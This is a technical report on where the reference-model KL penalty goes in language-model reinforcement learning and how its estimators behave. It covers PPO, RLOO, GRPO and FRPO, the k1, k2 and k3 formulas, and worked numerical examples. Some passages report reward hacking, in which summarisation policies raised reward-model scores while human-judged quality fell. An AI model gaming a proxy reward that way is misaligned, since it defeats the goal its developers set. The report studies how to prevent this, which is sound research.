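# The reference-model penalty in language-model reinforcement learning: where it is placed and what it preserves

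## The objective, the reference model and the divergence between them

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Developers then adjust the model, often by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, some procedure scores each response, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. This can move the model far from its starting point, so many training recipes include a penalty that grows as the model departs from a frozen earlier copy of itself.

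The model being trained is called the policy, written π. For a prompt x, it gives every possible response y a probability π(y|x). The reference model, ρ, is the frozen copy, usually the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began. The reward r(x, y) is a single number for the whole response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of several responses people prefer. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical case, in which a program extracts the final answer from a mathematical solution and returns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

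The standard objective is expected reward minus a weighted divergence:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

The expectation is over the training prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The penalty coefficient β sets how much the reward must increase to offset one more unit of divergence from ρ.

### Two directions of divergence

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is not symmetric, so the order of the arguments matters. The objective uses the reverse KL:

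KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[log π(y|x) − log ρ(y|x)], with y sampled from π

The difference in the brackets is the log-ratio. It is positive for a response that the policy produces more readily than the reference model does and negative for one it produces less readily, but its average over the policy's samples is never below zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The forward KL swaps the roles:

KL(ρ ‖ π) = E[log ρ(y|x) − log π(y|x)], with y sampled from ρ

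Suppose the reference model gives some response 10% of the time, and the policy drops that response completely while scaling up all the others in proportion. The reverse KL is then only about 0.11 nats, because it averages over the policy's own samples and the missing response contributes nothing directly. The forward KL is infinite. Textbooks therefore call the reverse direction mode-seeking and the forward direction mode-covering. This contrast fades when the two distributions are close. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that near a perfect match both directions have the same gradient to first order. Only the order of the arguments reliably identifies the direction, because the names are not used consistently. Tang and Munos (2025), for example, use "reverse" for KL(ρ ‖ π) in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

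### From whole responses to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Write yₜ for the token at position t and hₜ for everything before it, prompt included. Then

log π(y|x) − log ρ(y|x) = Σₜ [log π(yₜ|hₜ) − log ρ(yₜ|hₜ)]

Now average both sides over responses from the policy. The term at position t depends only on hₜ and yₜ, so later tokens average out of it. With hₜ held fixed, the average over yₜ is by definition the KL between the two next-token distributions at that point. What remains is the chain rule:

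KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[Σₜ KL(π(·|hₜ) ‖ ρ(·|hₜ))], with the prefixes hₜ sampled from π

The last condition, that prefixes come from the policy, is easy to overlook but changes the result. Suppose responses have two tokens, and the policy starts with A 90% of the time and the reference model 50%. The first position contributes 0.37 nats. If the two models agree after A but diverge by 2 nats after B, the second position contributes 0.1 × 2 nats, because the policy reaches B 10% of the time. The total is 0.57 nats. Sampling prefixes from the reference model would give 1.37 nats, which is not the reverse KL between the two models. Zucchet and Linderman state the general rule that prefixes must come from the first argument of the divergence. A policy can therefore lower its divergence either by matching the reference model at each prefix or by favouring prefixes where the two already match.

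Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so trainers estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, using one of three formulas called k1, k2 and k3.

### How training follows the objective

The optimiser needs the gradient of expected reward with respect to the model's parameters, yet the reward comes from a black box that it cannot differentiate. The policy gradient gets round this in two steps. For one prompt, expected reward is Σ π(y) r(y), and only π(y) depends on the parameters, so the gradient is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). The derivative of a logarithm then gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over the policy's own samples:

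∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

The vector ∇log π(y), called the score, points in the direction that makes response y more probable. Each training step samples some responses, multiplies each response's score by its reward, and moves the model's parameters along the average.

Setting the reward to 1 for every response gives an identity on which much of the dispute about the penalty turns:

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

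Because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, adding the same constant to every response's reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Trainers can therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt, to reduce noise in the gradient estimate. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

If the log-ratio is part of the reward, the reward depends on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of the objective has a second term. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that this term equals −β E[∇log π(y)], which is zero. The optimiser can therefore treat the log-ratio of each sampled response as a constant and still follow the correct gradient.

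This report refers often to two algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO takes several steps on each batch of samples, so the policy changes after generating the batch. To correct for this, PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's, and it clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1 so that no single batch moves the policy far. It usually also learns a value function, a network that predicts the remaining reward and supplies a baseline at each token. GRPO keeps the clipping but replaces the value function by sampling several responses to the same prompt and scoring each against the others. The "old" policy in the ratio is the one that generated the batch, not the reference model, so clipping limits how far the policy moves on each batch, and a separate penalty is needed to limit its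 total distance from the reference model.

### The ideal solution

If the policy could take any shape at all, the best one would have a simple form:

q(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues set out, takes the logarithm of q and substitutes it into KL(π ‖ q). For each prompt the objective becomes

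J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals q. Maximising penalised reward is therefore equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to q, not ρ. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret q as a posterior in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, with ρ as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

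A prompt with three possible responses makes this concrete. A is wrong, B and C are right, and β is 0.5.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

The products sum to 2.92, and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. Expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.76 at a divergence of about 0.45 nats, so the objective is 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.45, or roughly 0.54. A policy that never answered A and kept B and C in their old proportion would earn the full reward of 1, but its divergence would be 1.20 nats, which lowers the objective to 0.40. A policy that always answered B would have an objective of 0.20, below the 0.30 of the untrained reference model.

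B remains twice as probable as C, as it was in the reference model, because both earn the same reward. Without a penalty, every policy that avoids A scores exactly 1, so the objective does not favour one that still produces C. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call the extreme case distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because maximising the reward would concentrate all probability on the top-scoring responses.

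The formula also shows how quickly the reference model's influence weakens as β shrinks. With rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and almost 500 million at β = 0.05. At the lower value, the ideal policy is almost always right wherever the reference model has any appreciable chance of being right, and it mainly preserves ρ's relative probabilities among right answers.

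Training only approximates q. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained policies on a known reward and estimated the best reward attainable at each divergence. After two million sampled continuations, the policies were still well short of that best reward, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### How the penalty entered language-model training

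The reference-model penalty predates large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks to compose melodies and propose drug-like molecules. Their hand-written rewards, such as rules of music theory, captured only part of what makes a good melody, so they kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and penalised divergence from it. They wanted to retain what the network had learned from data and keep its samples diverse.

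Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and to rewards learned from human comparisons. They subtracted β times the log-ratio from the reward to encourage varied output and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, people judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

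Choosing β proved awkward, because runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and let β chase it:

eₜ = clip((KL(πₜ ‖ ρ) − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ · (1 + 0.1 · eₜ)

β rises when the divergence exceeds the target, pulling the policy back toward the reference model, and falls when the divergence is below the target. The clip limits each change to 2%. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, on continuations of 24 tokens, so the sentiment target allowed about 0.4 nats per token. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, traces the controller to an early variant of PPO that doubled or halved its coefficient to keep the divergence near a target. He adds that current practice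 has moved to a small constant β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no penalty.

A coding error in the same project showed that staying close to the reference model kept the text fluent but did not keep its content acceptable. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training favoured the worst-rated text while still holding the model close to natural language. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

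Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured how well the penalty protects against a faulty reward. They trained summarisation policies at a range of values of β and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened and the policies moved further from the reference model, people's ratings diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. This is over-optimisation, or reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to drop.

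Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, kept the penalty for this reason when they trained InstructGPT, with a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. At the strength they used, the penalty alone did not preserve all the models' earlier abilities. The trained models did worse than before on some public language benchmarks, so the team tried to repair the loss by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

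Preventing forgetting still became a stated purpose of the penalty. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues present the penalty as an answer to "catastrophic forgetting", giving the example of a model that is trained only to avoid toxic text and ends up repeating one harmless piece of nonsense. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) describe how the rationale has changed. The penalty was first used to stabilise optimisation, then to protect against reward hacking, and now, for reasoning models, to preserve the base model's capabilities. The change makes sense because an answer checker is much harder to fool than a reward model, but it means the penalty is now justified by the claim with the least support in these early experiments.

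The remaining questions are where to put the penalty and what it preserves. Early work subtracted it from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss and differentiates through it. Zhang and Ba recommend putting it in the loss for reasoning models, while Shah and colleagues, starting from the same objective, report better models when the log-ratio goes into the reward. Developers want to keep a model's knowledge, calibration, variety of answers and safety training, but the objective includes these only indirectly, by penalizing distance from a reference model that had them.

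## Putting the penalty in the reward, per token or per response

Because the optimiser can treat a sampled log-ratio as a constant, a trainer can compute the penalty once, subtract it from the score and pass the result to an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm. Ziegler and colleagues wrote this penalised reward for a whole response:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · [log π(y|x) − log ρ(y|x)]

The log-ratio in the brackets is a sum over tokens, which can be applied per token or per response. PPO implementations subtract each token's term from that token's reward. Leave-one-out methods subtract the whole sum from the response's score and assign the same result to every token. Without discounting or value-function errors, both methods have the same expected gradient, but one gradient estimate is noisier than the other.

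### The per-token recipe in PPO

Write dₜ for the log-ratio of token t and T for the number of tokens in the response. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, set out the rewards that open-source PPO implementations use:

rₜ = −β · dₜ for every token before the last

r_T = r(x, y) − β · d_T for the last token

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with the score at the end of the response and the penalty spread across its tokens.

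In each round of training, the policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores each complete response. The policy and the reference model each compute the log-probability of every token, and the difference is dₜ. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the trainer computes the sequence of rewards once, at sampling time, and then holds it fixed. For each token, it sums the rewards from that token to the end of the response to get the reward-to-go Gₜ. The simplest advantage is Gₜ − V(hₜ), where V is the value function. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that V predicts returns with the penalty already subtracted, so it has to learn both how far the rest of the response will diverge from the reference model and how well the response will score.

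A three-token response might have log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5 and a score of 1. The log-ratios sum to 0.6, so with β = 0.1 the penalised reward for the whole response is 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.94.

| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Reward-to-go | Whole-response reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The second token gets a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. On average, such bonuses never outweigh the penalties, because the expected log-ratio at any prefix is never negative. Longer responses therefore tend to get larger total penalties. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), which uses this method to train reasoning models, warns that this effect could stop a model from learning to reason at length.

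The size of the effect depends on β. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a fixed β of 0.05, or 0.0325 for its larger reward models. At 0.05, a policy that diverges from the reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token would lose 4 points of reward over an 8,000-token response, while a correct answer typically earns 1 point. The whole-response recipe has the same problem, because the total penalty is the same.

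### The whole response as one action

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, treat the prompt as the only state and the complete response as a single action. They sample k responses to each prompt, compute the penalised reward R for each, and subtract a baseline, the average R of the other k − 1 responses. This method is called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), after REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient with no clipping. Because each response's baseline is independent of that response, the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

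Suppose the three-token response is grouped with two others, a wrong one with a total log-ratio of 0.4 and a correct one with a total of 2.0.

| Response | Score | Total log-ratio | Penalised reward | Average of the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token example | 1 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.87 | −0.91 |
| Right, further from the reference | 1 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

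Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The penalty makes the advantages of the two right answers differ, so the one closer to the reference model is reinforced more strongly.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this simplification is justified because the next prefix is always the old prefix plus the chosen token, and the score arrives only at the end. They see little use in estimating the value of partial responses, and dropping the value function saves the memory needed for a separate model. Zhong and colleagues start from the same mismatch, a penalty on every token but a score only on the last. They conclude instead that the token-level formulation is right and the score is too sparse, so they learn a reward for each token from preference data. Both positions concern how best to learn from the score. For the penalty, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in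 *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the two formulations are equivalent when there is no discounting.

### Why the expected gradient is the same

The objectives are equivalent by the chain rule for KL. Tang and Munos derive the same result for the gradients, and their derivation also shows which log-ratios belong in each token's gradient term.

Start with the whole response as one unit. The gradient of the divergence is the average of the total log-ratio times the score vector ∇log π(y|x), and that vector is itself a sum over tokens:

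∇KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[Σₜ (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) · ∇log π(yₜ|hₜ)]

This is the whole-response recipe, in which every token's score vector has the full total as its weight. Now consider a log-ratio dₛ from a position s before t. Once the prefix hₜ is fixed, dₛ is fixed too, so it multiplies every possible choice of yₜ by the same number. The score vector averages to zero over those choices, so all the past log-ratios vanish on average, leaving

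∇KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[Σₜ (dₜ + dₜ₊₁ + … + d_T) · ∇log π(yₜ|hₜ)]

This is the per-token recipe with rewards-to-go. Future log-ratios do not vanish, because the choice of yₜ affects which prefixes come later and therefore how far the policy will diverge from the reference there.

The sum in the brackets has two parts. The token's own log-ratio dₜ gives the gradient of the next-token divergence at hₜ, with the prefix held fixed. The later log-ratios give the effect of yₜ on where the response goes next. Ignoring them can increase the total divergence. In the earlier two-token example, the models disagree about the second token only after B. The own-token term pushes the probability of B from 10% up towards 50%, to match the reference model at the first position. If the second position stayed as it was, the policy would choose B, with its 2 nats of later divergence, half the time, and the total would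 rise from 0.57 nats to 1. With the later log-ratios included, the probability of B settles near 12%, where the total divergence is lowest.

The past log-ratios contribute nothing on average, but they add noise. In the three-token example, the third token's whole-response reward is 0.01 lower than its reward-to-go because of log-ratios it could not have affected. The difference can be much larger over a long response. At β = 0.05, 10 nats of accumulated log-ratio shift the next token's reward by 0.5, half the value of a correct answer. Tang and Munos observe that dropping the past terms removes almost half the products in the estimate, which normally lowers its variance. The score causes no such difference, because it comes after every token and both recipes give each token the full score.

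RLOO's baseline reduces noise differently, by removing whatever the responses to a prompt have in common. Combining the two methods is awkward because the sampled responses usually have different prefixes after the first few tokens. The other responses are then little help in estimating how much penalty remains after a particular prefix. Tang and Munos note that useful baselines are hard to compute at the token level. PPO's value function is meant to provide one, but its estimates can be wrong.

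### Discounting and the value function

A discount factor γ below 1 multiplies a reward that arrives k tokens later by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the three rewards-to-go in the example become 0.76, 0.87 and 0.95. The whole-response recipe has nothing to discount because it has only one action, so the two recipes no longer have the same expected gradient.

Discounting also reduces the weight of the score relative to the penalty for early tokens. In a 1,000-token response with γ = 0.99, the first token's reward-to-go includes its own penalty at full weight but the final score at a weight of about 0.00004. The training signal for early tokens would then come almost entirely from the penalty. Lambert reports that nearly all implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback set γ to 1, because the score applies to the complete response and there is no principled reason to give early tokens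 less of it. He suggests that discounting may become relevant again for agents that call tools or browse the web, where a response contains distinct decisions with their own consequences.

The value function can introduce a bias even at γ = 1. Most PPO implementations compute the advantage by generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, which begins with the value function's one-step errors:

uₜ = rₜ + γ · V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

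Aₜ = uₜ + (γλ) · uₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · uₜ₊₂ + …

Here V is zero after the last token, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose V is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 before the example's three tokens. The one-step errors are then 0.08, 0.21 and 0.15.

| λ | Advantage of token 1 | Advantage of token 2 | Advantage of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

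At λ = 1, the value function's later predictions cancel, and each advantage is the reward-to-go minus the prediction made before the token. That prediction is only a baseline, so a poor value function makes the gradient noisier without biasing it. When λ is below 1, later predictions stay in the estimate and their errors bias the gradient.

This matters for the penalty because much of it comes from later tokens. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* used γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a common setting. With these values, a log-ratio 50 tokens ahead directly enters a token's advantage with a weight of only 0.08. The rest of its influence has to come through the value function V, which must have learned to predict divergence on that path. If V has learned to predict the score but not the penalty, the advantages of early tokens will leave out most of the penalty on the prefixes they lead to.

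Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the lower variance is not worth this bias. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients are less noisy than those of an agent trained from scratch. In their PPO runs, the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1.

### What group normalisation does to the penalty

When GRPO compares the responses in a group, it divides by the spread of their rewards as well as subtracting the mean:

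Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show why the penalty cannot simply go into rᵢ before this step.

Take a prompt that the policy answers correctly with probability p, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a large group, μ is p and σ is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting p leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the expected gradient of the raw reward is ∇p. So

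E[Aᵢ · ∇log π(y|x)] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 · arcsin √p]

The last step holds because 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the derivative of 2 · arcsin √p. Normalised GRPO therefore maximises 2 · arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of this function is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.1 and about 10 at p = 0.01, so a small increase in p raises the objective more on prompts that the policy almost never solves and, by symmetry, on prompts that it almost always solves.

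Adding a reference-model penalty to this objective gives 2 · arcsin √p − β · KL, whose gradient is ∇p/σ − β · ∇KL. Now write D for a response's total log-ratio and suppose the trainer subtracts β · D from the reward before normalising. The standard deviation changes to σ′, where

σ′² = p(1 − p) − 2β · Cov(r, D) + β² · Var(D)

and the expected gradient becomes (∇p − β · ∇KL) / σ′. The division has rescaled the penalty along with the reward. If the penalties vary little within the group, the penalty's coefficient is about 2β for a prompt with p = 0.5 and 10β for one with p = 0.01.

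Yao and colleagues call this placement structurally incorrect, but their judgment assumes the goal is to maximize 2 · arcsin √p − β · KL. The standard objective is p − β · KL, and dividing by σ′ does not change the direction of its gradient on a single prompt. Under the standard objective, then, the placement weights reward against divergence correctly on each prompt and distorts only how much each prompt counts.

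That distortion becomes severe when all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward. Suppose four responses are all correct and have total log-ratios of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Without a penalty, σ is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, so implementations usually skip it. With β = 0.1 in the reward, the penalised rewards are 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, and normalisation scales these small differences up to advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The first and last are larger in magnitude than the advantages of 1 and −1 that correctness alone produces in a group with two right answers and two wrong ones.

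On prompts that the policy always or never solves, changing β has almost no effect on the penalty's strength. At β = 0.01, the differences and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller, so the advantages are almost the same. They shrink slightly because implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.

Yao and colleagues' training runs collapsed when they put the penalty inside the normalised reward, and they say their theory predicts this. The theory predicts that the penalty will be badly weighted, but it does not show that bad weighting must lead to collapse.

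### Adding the future cost after normalisation

One solution is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts only the group mean, and Lambert shows that its advantage is the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor. Reward and penalty are then additive again, so the penalty can go into the reward. But removing the division also removes the extra weight it gives to hard prompts, where one correct answer among many failures may be the most useful signal in the batch.

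Yao and colleagues keep the normalisation and move the penalty. Their method, Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO), computes the advantage from the unpenalised rewards and then subtracts the future log-ratios for each token:

Aᵢ,ₜ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ − β · (dᵢ,ₜ + dᵢ,ₜ₊₁ + … + dᵢ,T)

This sum also appears in the sequence-level gradient, so the penalty has the correct expected gradient and its coefficient stays at β regardless of the group's rewards. Computing it takes only a running total, from the last token to the first, of log-ratios the trainer already has, with no value function or extra pass through either model.

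If half the group is right, a correct response has a normalised advantage of 1, and the three tokens of the running example receive 0.94, 0.96 and 0.95, the same as their rewards-to-go in PPO. If a tenth of the group is right, the same response has a normalised advantage of 3, and the tokens receive 2.94, 2.96 and 2.95, because the signal from the reward triples while the penalty stays the same. In the group of four correct answers, the first tokens receive between −0.06 and −0.12, a small push instead of the large one that normalisation produced.

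Yao and colleagues also considered normalising the penalised reward-to-go separately at each token position. They rejected this because a small group gives poor estimates of the mean and spread, and the estimates get worse at later positions, where shorter responses have already ended. They used five responses per prompt, so the last tokens of the longest response would often have no other responses to be compared with.

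They also object that penalising the whole response before normalisation gives every token the same advantage, which loses the token-by-token information in the penalty. This objection is weaker than the one about scaling, because RLOO loses the same information and still has the correct expected gradient. The loss increases the variance of the gradient estimate but introduces no bias.

FRPO also makes the strength of the penalty vary between prompts. Its gradient for one prompt is proportional to ∇p − βσ · ∇KL, so the effective penalty coefficient is βσ rather than β. With β = 0.1, that coefficient is 0.05 when the policy solves the prompt half the time and 0.01 when it solves it 1% or 99% of the time. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, on the hardest and easiest prompts, and the ideal policy is no longer the q that the standard objective gives at a single β. Standard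 GRPO has the same variation in principle, because it also leaves the penalty out of the normalised reward. But it puts the penalty in the loss as a separate term for each token, and differentiating that term leaves out the token's effect on the penalties for later tokens.

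## Putting the penalty in the loss

In GRPO, the training software differentiates the penalty instead of treating it as a fixed number. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write out the objective in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. For a group of G responses to one prompt, where response i has Tᵢ tokens, it is

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ [Cᵢ,ₜ − β · k3ᵢ,ₜ]

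Here C is PPO's clipped product of advantage and probability ratio, and k3 is an estimate of the reverse KL from one sampled token. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is not the gradient of the reverse KL.

### Three estimates of one divergence

The formulas k1, k2 and k3 come from a note by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. Schulman says that reinforcement learning often uses the KL only as a diagnostic. The note compares the formulas as ways to measure the KL and does not cover what happens when a trainer differentiates them.

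For a single choice y, let d be the log-ratio and let w be the inverse ratio ρ(y)/π(y), which equals exp(−d). Then

k1 = d

k2 = d²/2

k3 = d + w − 1

k1 is the log-ratio itself, so it is right on average, but individual values are noisy and often negative. k2 is never negative and varies less. Its average is a different divergence, but one that matches the KL to second order when the two distributions are close.

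k3 removes this bias. It adds w − 1 to k1, and the average of w is Σ π(y) · ρ(y)/π(y) = Σ ρ(y) = 1, so the addition averages to zero. Statisticians call such a term a control variate: it leaves the average alone but can cancel some of the noise. k3 is also never negative, because the logarithm of w never exceeds w − 1.

Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the true divergence was 0.5, the ratios were 2 for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3, and k2 was off by 25% on average. He concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

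That ranking does not hold everywhere. Suppose the policy chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the reference model chooses each half the time.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the sample is A | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| Value if the sample is B | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |
| Standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The true divergence is 0.368, so k1 and k3 are both right on average, but k3 is slightly noisier because w is 5 for option B. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that k3 can have infinite variance, and that it is biased if the reference model can produce outcomes to which the policy gives zero probability. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so this bias doesn't arise under ordinary sampling, but large ratios can still occur.

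DeepSeek adopted k3 in 2024, when it introduced GRPO to train DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) traces the choice to k3's low variance and non-negativity, which were expected to stabilise training. Putting the penalty in the loss also kept it out of GRPO's group normalisation. Liu and colleagues object that low variance and non-negativity are advantages when k3 is used as a measurement, but the optimiser uses only the gradient of a loss term, never its value.

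### What differentiation leaves out

The reverse KL depends on the policy's parameters in two ways. They determine the log-ratio of each response, and they determine how often the policy samples that response. For any formula k whose average is always the reverse KL, Tang and Munos therefore split the gradient into two parts:

∇KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y)]

The gradient of the expected penalty has a direct part, E[∇k], and a sampling part, E[k · ∇log π(y)]. When a trainer puts k in the loss, the software differentiates the formula at responses the policy has already produced, so it computes only the direct part. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise explains that sampled KL losses are biased because the average is over the policy's own distribution, so averaging and differentiating do not commute.

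The reference model is frozen, so the derivative of d is ∇log π(y) and the derivative of w is −w · ∇log π(y). The three formulas then have these derivatives:

∇k1 = ∇log π(y)

∇k2 = d · ∇log π(y)

∇k3 = (1 − w) · ∇log π(y)

Each derivative is the score vector times a weight. For k1 the weight is 1 for every response, and the average score is zero, so the gradient of k1 in the loss is zero on average. The reference model does not appear in this derivative. Putting k1 in the loss has the same effect as subtracting the constant β from every reward, which only adds noise. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, training with k1 in the loss looked almost the same as training with no penalty.

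The average derivative of k2 is E[d · ∇log π(y)], the same reverse-KL gradient that a trainer gets by putting k1 in the reward. Putting k2 in the loss therefore gives the right gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence for responses sampled from the current policy, treating each whole response as one choice.

For k3, the constant 1 in the weight averages out and leaves

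E[∇k3] = −E[w · ∇log π(y)] = −Σ ρ(y) · ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(ρ ‖ π)

Multiplying by w turns an average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference model's samples, so putting k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL.

In the two-option example, we can take the gradient with respect to A's logit, the number the model converts into A's probability. The score is then 0.1 when the policy samples A and −0.9 when it samples B.

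| Formula in the loss | Weight for A | Weight for B | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.444 | −4 | 0.400 |

A positive gradient means the optimiser lowers A's logit, which moves the policy back towards the reference model. The k3 gradient is about twice as large as the reverse KL gradient. If the policy were closer to the reference model, at 55% and 45%, the two gradients would be almost equal, at 0.0500 for k3 and 0.0497 for the reverse KL.

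The sampling part of k3 accounts for the difference. In the example it is 0.198 − 0.400, or about −0.202. Using k3 in the reward alone would therefore push the policy further from the reference model, because k3 is larger for B, which the policy already underuses, and a larger penalty makes B rarer still. Shah and colleagues point out that using the same estimate in both the reward and the loss recovers the correct gradient. The weights then add up to k3 + (1 − w), which equals d.

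Tang and Munos argue that the pull of k3 towards the reference model is an accident. They multiply the control variate by a number λ, which has nothing to do with the λ in GAE:

k(λ) = d + λ · (w − 1)

The average of k(λ) is the reverse KL for every λ, but the average of its derivative is λ · ∇KL(ρ ‖ π), so all of the regularisation comes from a term added only to reduce noise. In the example, the expected gradient is 0 at λ = 0, 0.40 at λ = 1 and 0.80 at λ = 2. At λ = −1 it is −0.40, so the loss pushes the policy away from the reference model while still estimating the divergence correctly.

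When λ is about 0.494, the estimate is 0.368 whether the policy samples A or B, and the expected gradient is 0.198, which is correct. The sampling part vanishes because a constant times the score averages to zero. Differentiating a noiseless estimate would therefore give the correct gradient. But Schulman found that the λ with the lowest variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate. With more than two options, usually no single λ will remove all the noise.

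### Far from the reference model

The weights of k2 and k3 are nearly equal when the policy and the reference model agree, but they diverge quickly when the models differ.

| Policy's probability relative to the reference model's | Weight from k2 | Weight from k3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| Half | −0.69 | −1 |
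| One tenth | −2.3 | −9 |
| One thousandth | −6.9 | −999 |

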